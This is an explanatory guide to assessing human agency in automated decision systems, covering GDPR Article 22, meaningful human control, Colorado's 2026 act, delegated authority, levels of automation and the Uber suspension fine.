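# Human-agency assessments for AI deployments: who is affected, what authority is delegated, and how appeals work

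## What a human-agency assessment examines

A human-agency assessment examines whether people keep real control over decisions that an automated system makes or shapes. Most of these decisions are ordinary, such as who gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or an account. The assessor looks beyond the software to the staff who work with it, the rules they follow and the people its outputs affect. Even a fairly accurate model can be deployed in a way that leaves nobody able to correct a mistake.

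A bank refuses someone a loan of €8,000 after a statistical model scores the application below the bank's cut-off. The refusal letter carries an employee's name, but the applicant would get the same letter in each of three cases. If the software sent the letter and printed the signature, the decision was fully automated. If the employee read the score next to the payslips, telephoned the applicant about a gap in the record, and could have lent the money anyway, the score was a recommendation and the employee decided. If the employee had forty seconds, saw only the score and the word "refuse", and needed a manager's permission to do anything except click "confirm", the employee made the decision in name only.

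Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which are easy to confuse. In the bank, these are the score, the word "refuse", the employee's judgement and the letter. When the employee can only click "confirm", they are no longer making a decision, although the paperwork still records one.

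### The four questions

An assessor needs to find out who is affected, what the organisation has delegated to the system, where a person can intervene, and how errors get corrected. No single standard is called a "human-agency assessment". Data protection law and AI law both require assessments that partly cover these four questions, which draw on ideas from law, policy and philosophy.

The vocabulary varies just as much, so this section defines three terms. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses an automated system to make or shape decisions about people; here, the bank. An *affected person* is anyone whose rights, money, work or access to services change because of a decision, even if they never use the system. A *material deployment* is a use of the system that has a real influence on decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The tests for "similarly serious" need separate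 treatment.

*Delegated authority* is what the system may do, under the rules or in practice, without a person first deciding. Rules and practice can differ, as when a bank's manual reserves every refusal for staff but the bank has too few staff to decide them all. A *reviewer* is a person who examines an output before it takes effect and can change the outcome, and a *review point* is the defined moment when this happens. A *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement, even if a person formally signs it. A refusal that a staff member signs after forty seconds is therefore in the same category as a letter the software sends by itself.

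*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An *appeal* is an affected person's request to have a decision reconsidered. A *disparate effect* is a difference between groups in how often their members are refused, are reviewed, can appeal, or have wrong decisions corrected.

Five rates measure all this. Suppose the bank's system processes 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers check all 1,000 outputs and change 60, of which 40 were wrong and 20 were right. The bank then refuses 400 applicants, of whom 20 appeal and 8 win.

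| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Catch rate | Share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers change | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| False-override rate | Share of the system's correct outputs that reviewers change | 20 of 900, or about 2% |
| Appeal rate | Share of adverse decisions that people appeal | 20 of 400, or 5% |
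| Overturn rate | Share of decided appeals that change the decision in the person's favour | 8 of 20, or 40% |

A deployer can get the override rate from its logs. The catch rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. One way is to place *seeded cases*, test cases with known right answers, among real ones and see whether reviewers notice the errors.

### When a person's involvement counts

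The legal starting point is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must let the person obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself lay down suitable safeguards.

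Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads Article 22 as a general prohibition, although it is worded as an individual right. On this reading, the deployer must provide human review before a decision takes effect, even if the person affected doesn't ask for it. Where an exception applies, the review takes place after the decision, on request. The bank can therefore comply either by having a person decide each loan or by automating the decisions under an exception and reconsidering them on request.

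Everything then hangs on the word "solely". The Irish regulator's plain-language summary, the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it runs "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let a bank escape the rule by hiring someone to click. The EU's data protection regulators saw the problem early. Their 2017 guidance required oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and required the person carrying it out to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the available data. (How regulators have since filled in those criteria belongs with the design of review points.)

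The guidance formally closes the gap, but Levitina points out that a deployer may still adopt the narrow reading, treat its nominal reviewer as sufficient, and conclude that it need not tell people about the automation. People who don't know they were scored are unlikely to be able to complain that nobody checked the score.

Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records. The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but none is law yet. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

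*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) introduced the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp, drawing on three settings. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is far too long in an emergency. EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and officers who receive an algorithm's suggestion to search a passenger are in theory free to ignore it. Facebook content moderators had a few seconds per item. The evidence is uneven, because the driving figures come from published experiments, while the claim that officers follow every lead in practice rests partly on conversations with people who know the work.

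From these cases Wagner derived seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from meaningful agency:

1. Time: the less of it the reviewer has for the task, the more likely quasi-automation becomes.
2. Qualification: so too with a reviewer who lacks the skills the task needs.
3. Liability: the more legal blame falls on the reviewer when things fail, the likelier it is that the organisation keeps a person there to absorb it.
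4. Support: psychological and other help with demanding or disturbing work counts against quasi-automation.
5. Adaptation: a system should fit the people who operate it, and a reviewer who must constantly fit the system is a bad sign.
6. Information: the reviewer needs access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
7. Agency: the reviewer needs the authority to change decisions, and should use it regularly.

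Wagner's third criterion treats heavy personal liability combined with little power as a warning, because it shields both the system and its owner from scrutiny. This is surprising, since organisations tend to offer a named, accountable employee as reassurance. The seventh criterion is the weakest. A reviewer who almost never disagrees may be inattentive, or may be working with a system that is almost never wrong, and an assessor cannot tell which from the frequency of disagreement alone. Wagner also sets no thresholds, so an assessor can use the list to judge that forty seconds for a review is worse than ten minutes, but not to judge whether ten minutes is enough.

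The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes up the concept in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight that cites Wagner. The EDPS reasons that a process is in effect equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. When operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the process as automated by default and organise their oversight accordingly. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so this is design advice and does not extend Article 22.

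### Control before the moment of decision

On 8 April 2019, European policy widened the test beyond what one person does with one case. An independent group set up by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines that day, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) still build on the guidelines' terms in *AI and Human Oversight*. They define human agency as the capacity of individuals to make informed decisions, and they distinguish three kinds of oversight. A person *in the loop* takes part in the system's decisions as they happen, a person *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *in command* holds ultimate authority over the system.

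These labels describe a person's position relative to the system, but not whether the person can do anything in that position. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that people may have little room to override a system.

A philosophical account of "meaningful human control" offers a stricter test. The phrase began in the debate over autonomous weapons and has since spread to many other settings (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define the phrase, and suggests that its ideas apply equally to automated decision-making with machine learning. The paper starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is properly their own.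 The paper turns these two conditions into requirements for a system together with the people around it.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to both the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The factual requirement is a pair of conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In the bank's case, the system would flag the application if the applicant were unable to repay, and would not flag it if the applicant were able to repay. Both conditionals must hold across a wide range of circumstances, and for a probabilistic system someone has to set a threshold for how reliably they must hold. Good results on past data are not enough. The paper's example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. A credit model that relies on postcodes could similarly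 do well for years and still flag solvent applicants because of where they live. The system must also respond to human purposes, so if the bank came to think that a spell of illness should no longer count against anyone, the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. Each meets only half of the condition, so nobody is in control. The same would be true if a software vendor knew a system's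 limits but left responsibility for its use to a loan officer who overestimated it.

On this account, no person has to be present when a decision is made. A credit committee that understands the model, sets its limits and answers for the results may keep the bank's lending under meaningful human control even if software issues every refusal. Under Article 22, those refusals would still be solely automated because no person took part in them. An assessor therefore has to record both whether the lending is under meaningful human control and whether a person takes part in each decision, and a good finding on one does not make up for a bad finding on the other.

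### The reviewer's agency and the affected person's

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their conditions do not settle whose reasons a system should track, except that the reasons must be human. A system can meet the conditions while pursuing bad goals. For example, a bank's system could track the bank's reasons perfectly in every refusal without taking the applicant's reasons into account.

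"Human agency" covers two things, and a deployment can preserve one while removing the other. One is the reviewer's agency, the power to examine an output and change it. Wagner's criteria concern this power, which people well above the level of a loan officer can also lack. The EDPS cites the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

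Affected people have agency when they know that a decision is being made, can contribute their own facts and arguments, and can get the decision changed if it is wrong. Suppose a bank uses an automated score to assess loan applications, and its reviewers have an hour per file, good training and full authority to overturn the score, which they do whenever they see cause. If an applicant never learns that there was a score, she can't point out that a debt counted against her belongs to someone with the same name. She has no agency, even though the reviewers have plenty. An online lender where no person reviews the first decision can still give applicants agency if it tells them at once which facts counted against them, lets them correct the record, and passes any dispute to an employee who can grant the loan.

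Article 22 contains both ideas. Its general rule protects people by putting another person's judgement between them and the machine, and the safeguards attached to its exceptions let people act for themselves. People who use those safeguards still depend on the deployer. Levitina observes that people who obtain a human review have no influence over its quality, because they cannot choose the reviewer or see how long the reviewer spent on the file.

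## Which deployments count and who is affected

Most organisations use far more software to process personal data than they could assess, so they need a way to identify the material deployments. Lawmakers have written tests for how serious a decision is and for how much a system influences it. They disagree mostly about the test for influence.

### Which decisions are serious

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has set out in some detail what makes a decision serious. The ICO revised its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March 2026, after Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, so its wording may change.

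Under the draft, the UK rules apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person and no person is meaningfully involved. A "decision" is a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. This definition is broad, but it requires the system to evaluate personal information in some way. For example, a lettings platform's system makes a decision when it analyses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. A shop's website that rejects a type of payment card does not make a decision, because someone at the shop chose the accepted cards in advance.

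That limit is sensible as law but awkward for an assessor. Suppose a college's software rejects every applicant whose grade is below a minimum set by a committee. The committee made the decision, but if someone mistypes a qualified applicant's grade as below the minimum, the software still rejects them and nobody notices. An assessor should keep such a system on the list and examine how the college set the rule and who checks the data.

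A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as refusing a visa, setting a tax bill or issuing a fine. It is also significant if it has a comparable effect on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices, as the automatic refusal of online credit does. For doubtful cases, the ICO asks how far the decision affects a person's:

- financial circumstances
- employment
- health
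- education
- housing
- access to essential public and private services
- reputation
- behaviour
- choices

The ICO goes well beyond the usual examples of loans and jobs to include trust ratings, discriminatory offers and a game that profiles children to keep them playing. A video service's recommendations usually don't count, even though they influence what people watch.

A decision that is trivial for one person can be serious for another. When a bank's fraud system freezes an account for two days, a customer with savings elsewhere is inconvenienced, while a customer whose rent is due the next morning may fall into arrears. The ICO advises deployers to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they are confident that they can accurately separate the people who will suffer serious effects from those who won't. This advice is practical because the bank would otherwise have to know each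 customer's savings, rent date and dependants, and would be collecting that information in order to withhold protection from some of them. Applying the safeguards to everyone means that some go to people who hardly need them, which costs little if the safeguard is a telephone line but a lot if it is a trained reviewer for every case.

### When a score is already the decision

Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, and each can point to the other as the decision-maker. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders estimates of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on, and SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their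 weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score had a serious effect on the applicant. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

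Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a solely automated decision depends on what the recipient does with it, so a supplier may be making such decisions for one customer and not for another. An assessor at a bank that buys scores therefore needs to know how often a low score ends in refusal. If 297 of 300 applicants below the cut-off are refused, the bank will struggle to describe the score as one factor among many. But the Court set no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement is not conclusive, because careful loan officers working from the payslips might have refused most of the same people. The ruling does not bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU.

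### Colorado's test of influence

Coverage under Colorado's law depends mainly on how much a system influences a decision, and much less on whether a person was involved. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the new act drops the earlier law's mandatory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. Colorado therefore doesn't require deployers to carry out an assessment, but the act's definitions are still useful for deciding what to assess.

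The act covers decisions in seven domains: education, employment, residential property, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A decision counts if it concerns a person's access to one of these, or their eligibility, selection or compensation. Prices and other terms also count if they are likely to deny or seriously limit someone's access. The act protects employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a person doing business there. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the act covers non-profits and does not exempt small organisations.

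The act excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers, as well as tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. Advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention and low-stakes routine work such as scheduling are excluded too. The act therefore doesn't cover a social network that blocks someone's account. It most likely doesn't cover a bank that freezes an account on suspicion of fraud either, although the ICO gives this as an example of a decision that can be significant. Coverage is also limited in two of the seven domains. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the act doesn't apply to organisations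 covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

Within the seven domains, everything depends on whether the system "materially influences" the decision. The definition has two parts, and both must be met:

1. The output is a "non-de minimis" factor (one that is more than negligible) in making the decision.
2. The output affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying.

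Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The act doesn't specify how much influence is more than negligible, and leaves that for the Attorney General to clarify in rules.

In August 2026 the Attorney General's office proposed two competing standards for when an AI output is negligible to a decision, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, an output is negligible only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it is negligible if it isn't a "substantial factor". An output may fall short of that if other information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker sees it (or it filters what the decision-maker sees), and the outcome is consistent with it. They differ in what a deployer can use to rebut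 the presumption.

Suppose a loan officer in Denver opens a file marked "high risk", spends twenty minutes on the payslips and bank statements, and refuses the loan. The presumption applies under both standards. Under Standard 1, the lender's best evidence would be a note of the officer's own view written before the score appeared, although the draft also accepts other persuasive evidence of independent judgement. Under Standard 2, the twenty minutes may be enough if the documents supported a refusal and the officer had the authority and knowledge to decide. It doesn't matter under Standard 2 whether the officer saw the score first, which is a weakness because an officer who has already read "high risk" may take an ambiguous payslip as confirmation. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) concluded that Standard 2 would make the act easier for deployers to escape.

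Industry groups wanted a still narrower test. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. It cited California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, those rules do not apply to a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The Denver loan would probably fall outside California's rules.

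Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that a revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw supports that choice but objects to the consistency condition, under which a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool is presumed to have been influenced by it. This objection about causation is fair, and it applies equally to the refusal figures in the SCHUFA case. But the presumption can be rebutted, and only the deployer can keep the records needed to do so, since an applicant cannot show what a loan officer was thinking. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, testified on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

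The Attorney General adopted final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. Under the final text as Staney describes it, an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person is presumed to have material influence if it is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". Staney doesn't mention the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. If that condition was dropped, the presumption is wider than the one Crenshaw objected to, because it also covers a recruiter who saw a candidate's score and went against it. Staney writes that to rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what other material the recruiter consulted, how much time they could spend on the decision, and their power to reject the score.

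Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's notice, record-keeping and review duties. Deployers get 60 days to fix a violation that the Attorney General considers fixable, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires at the start of 2030. People affected get no new right to sue, but they keep their existing rights under discrimination and consumer law. After an adverse outcome, they can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. Enforcement may be light at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the act would need 0.4 of a full-time post, and Crenshaw reports that the Attorney General intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

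### How the "decision support" label keeps systems out

A test limited to solely automated decisions lets deployers leave out a system by describing it as an aid to staff. This label may greatly affect how many systems are counted. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, rising to 10% among large ones. The ICO notes that many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement.

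That inference largely assumes that the organisations' descriptions are accurate. A business that employs someone to click "confirm" could truthfully say in a survey that a person is involved. Among UK organisations that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs, but only 67% report significant checking. This suggests that a fair amount of checking is light, but both figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI use, so they can't show how many businesses have mislabelled a system.

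The number of deployments counted also depends heavily on the definition used. In a 2024 survey of financial firms that the ICO cites, 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The survey must define automated decision-making more loosely than the ICO does. The UK government avoids this problem in its register of algorithmic tools by asking central government bodies to list any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. By November 2025, the register listed more than 100 systems, including ones used to score benefit claims for risk and to choose whom to investigate for tax.

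An influence test is better than a test of human involvement for choosing what to assess. The assessment is partly meant to find out whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful, so a deployer that uses that question to decide what to assess has assumed the answer. A sensible rule is to judge seriousness by the ICO's list and influence by Colorado's two-part definition, regardless of what the vendor or deployer calls the product. With this rule, deployers will spend some time assessing systems whose reviewers turn out to be excellent.

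### Listing the people affected

Once a deployment is in scope, the assessor lists everyone it affects. Legal definitions are a poor guide because they cover one person at a time. In the UK, whether a decision is significant depends on its effect on the person whose data the system processes, and Colorado's law protects the person being evaluated. Neither definition covers the children of a parent who is refused housing support. The EU's AI Act is closer to what the assessor needs, since Article 27 will require some deployers of high-risk systems to identify the groups likely to be affected in the specific context of use.

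Suppose a city's housing-benefit office receives 10,300 online claims a month. Its software rejects 300 of them as incomplete or inconsistent before any member of staff sees them. It then scores the other 10,000 for fraud risk, pays most of them, and pauses 600 payments until a caseworker has checked the claim. It also sets the caseworkers' queues and daily targets. The assessor's list might look like this:

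| Group | Number | Severity | Reversibility | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants whose payments are paused | 600 a month | High: the rent may go unpaid | Back-payment restores the money but may not undo late fees or an eviction notice | Next rent date, often within two weeks |
| Claimants rejected before anyone sees the claim | 300 a month | High: no benefit at all | Poor if a new claim can't be backdated | Next rent date, though the claimant may not realise for weeks |
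| Partners and children in both groups | About 1,100 a month | High if the household loses its home | A change of school or a period of homelessness can't be undone | One to three months |
| Caseworkers managed by the software | 40 | Moderate: workload, appraisals, discipline | Mostly reversible | Months |
| Claimants in the first two groups who are less able to object | About 200 a month | Same loss, for longer | Worse, because correction comes late or never | As for the first two groups |

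The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The first row is the easiest to fill in, because the software logs every paused payment. The second is easy to miss. If the caseworkers' records begin when a claim reaches them, those records omit the 300 rejected claims, and any human-review figure based on them will look complete when it isn't. The assessor finds the missing claims by comparing the number of forms submitted with the number of files opened. The same happens in hiring when software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 100. However carefully the recruiter reads those, the other 1,900 applicants get no human review.

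The assessor can count partners and children from the claim forms if the forms record household members, and otherwise estimate their number from average household size. For workers, the assessor should look at pay, shifts, targets and discipline. The ICO gives the example of a factory where an algorithm predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for every shift. A second reason to list the benefit office's caseworkers is that they are also the reviewers, and the software that sets their targets affects how long they can spend on each claim.

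People who are less able to object include children, disabled people, and those who know little of the deployer's language, lack reliable internet access, or fear that a complaint will draw attention to their immigration status. Complaint figures can't be used to count them because they are the least likely to complain. Requests for interpreters or paper forms, and claims completed by a support worker, give a rough minimum. The assessor should also talk to advice agencies and tenants' groups, who see people who have stopped dealing with the office.

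The columns follow the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), where the severity of a harm depends on its scale, how many people it reaches and whether it can be remedied. Under the principles, a business that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable. Multiplying the columns into a single risk score can obscure grave harms that affect few people. For example, five evictions could get the same score as 5,000 letters that arrive a day late.

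Assessors are most likely to leave out the time-to-harm column, which they need to compare with the time a correction takes. If an office wrongly pauses a payment to someone whose rent is due in nine days, and takes six weeks to decide an appeal, a successful appeal will restore the money but can't prevent the arrears. To protect people in that position, the office has to catch the error before it pauses the payment, or keep paying while it checks.

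## What authority is delegated to the system

Who pauses a housing-benefit payment determines whether the office can catch an error first. Suppose the office's manual reserves every decision for caseworkers and lets the software only flag suspicious claims, but in practice the payment stops as soon as the software flags a claim. A caseworker who opens the file some days later can only decide whether to restart the payment.

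To find such gaps, an assessor breaks the decision process into acts, each small enough for one person or one program to perform. Seven are usually enough: selecting a case, gathering facts, scoring, recommending, deciding, carrying out and reversing. The assessor records who may perform each act, within what limits, and who can withdraw the permission. For the office's fraud check, the record might look like this:

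| Act | Who performs it | Limits | Who can withdraw the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a case | Software | Complete claims only | Head of benefits |
| Gather facts | Software | May read tax and tenancy records, but not change them | Data protection officer |
| Score | Software | The model version that the office approved in March | Head of benefits |
| Recommend | Software marks claims that score above 80 | The fraud manager sets the threshold | Fraud manager |
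| Decide | Software decides to pause; a caseworker decides whether to resume payment or refuse the claim | No maximum length for a pause | Nobody in particular |
| Carry out | Software pays or withholds the money | One month's benefit per claim | Finance director |
| Reverse | A caseworker can release the payment | No power to refund late fees | Head of benefits |

The row for deciding contradicts the manual. It also shows that a pause can last indefinitely and that nobody has clear authority to stop the software from pausing payments. If a faulty data feed made the software pause every claim from one housing estate on a Friday evening, staff might spend the weekend looking for someone with the authority to turn it off.

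Gathering facts and scoring need their own rows even though neither stops a payment. Darapaneni and colleagues divide a system's authority into rights to access data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions, and point out that ordinary access control covers only access to data. For example, the office may have good reason to let software read tenancy records but not want it to infer from them that two claimants are a couple.

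### Levels of automation

Engineers have worked for decades on how to divide tasks between people and machines. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels of automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. They did so because one system can automate some functions fully and others hardly at all. The benefit office has automated the first two completely. It has also automated the decision to pause a payment, but caseworkers decide whether to refuse a claim.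 The model has no separate function for reversal, so an assessor has to add it.

The middle levels of the ten-level scale are the most useful for decisions about people. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a caseworker's screen, but if the caseworker is on holiday, nothing happens at level 5, while the computer proceeds at level 6.

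Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a newer scale for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Each level describes the role that remains for the agent's user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks | Plan and direct all the work |
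| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Approve, refuse or supply missing details such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

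Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design choice separate from its capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency. The level therefore doesn't indicate how much harm an agent could do, and the assessor also has to record the agent's tools.

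A bigger limitation of the scale is that the person affected by a decision may not be the "user", meaning whoever asks the agent to do something. For example, a caseworker could collaborate closely with an agent at level 2 while the benefit claimant has no say. Feng and colleagues say the user may also be another AI agent, so the "approver" at level 4 could be another program. An assessor who finds that a deployment requires approval should check that a person gives it.

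### How authority outgrows the rules

The level of authority set on paper describes what the deployer intended, but Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, argues that authority often moves to a system through its interface design, without anyone deciding to transfer it. In one example, an agent at a billing desk drafts replies that staff edit and send. Authority shifts to the agent if the company adds one-click sending, lets the agent update case records, or leaves it to handle "routine" cases alone. Speed targets have a similar effect, because accepting a draft is quicker than checking it. The example shows how this shift could happen, but not how common it is.

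Defaults transfer authority to the system whenever staff are absent or busy. Suppose the benefit office sets its software to close a paused claim after ten working days unless a caseworker intervenes. Caseworkers can stop any closure, but if half of them are ill for a fortnight, the software will close the claims that nobody looked at. To find these defaults, an assessor can work out what would still happen to affected people if every employee stayed at home for a month, and count all of it as within the system's authority.

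Changing a threshold can take decisions away from people without any change to the written policy. Imagine a bank whose software refuses loan applications that score below 30 out of 100, approves those above 60, and sends the rest to loan officers. Out of 1,000 applications, 350 would go to the officers. When a backlog builds up, an analyst raises the lower threshold to 40, and the software now refuses 120 of those 350 automatically. The bank can still truthfully claim that officers decide every borderline case, because the analyst has changed which cases are borderline. An assessor therefore needs the history of each threshold and the names of the people who can change it.

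A ranking can also amount to a refusal, as when a recruiter reads only the top 100 of 2,000 applications. The employer may have no rule about stopping at 100, so the assessor should use the access logs to find the lowest-ranked application opened for each recent vacancy. If that rank hardly varies from one vacancy to the next, it is the cut-off in practice.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for leaving decisions about drivers' accounts to software. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The case covers 2018 to 2022. It began with a complaint from 171 French drivers, which reached the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

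The authority found that Uber's software temporarily suspended a driver's account when it detected signs of fraud or when the driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the account permanently. According to Sterling, the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

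The Dutch data protection authority concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about the automation (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The French regulator CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (PPC Land, 2026).

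Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber called the practices "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and said it now provides human reviews and lets drivers appeal.

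Good records should settle the dispute about permanent deactivations, since they would show whether an employee opened each driver's file before the account closed. Uber's other points don't refute the finding on temporary suspensions. The figure of 126 excludes everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the authority has not published a count of the drivers affected. A shorter suspension reduces a driver's losses but doesn't change who made the decision. An appeal can restore the account, but only after the driver has lost fares. According to the authority, software scored these drivers, decided to suspend them and carried out the suspension, much as software pauses payments at the benefit office.

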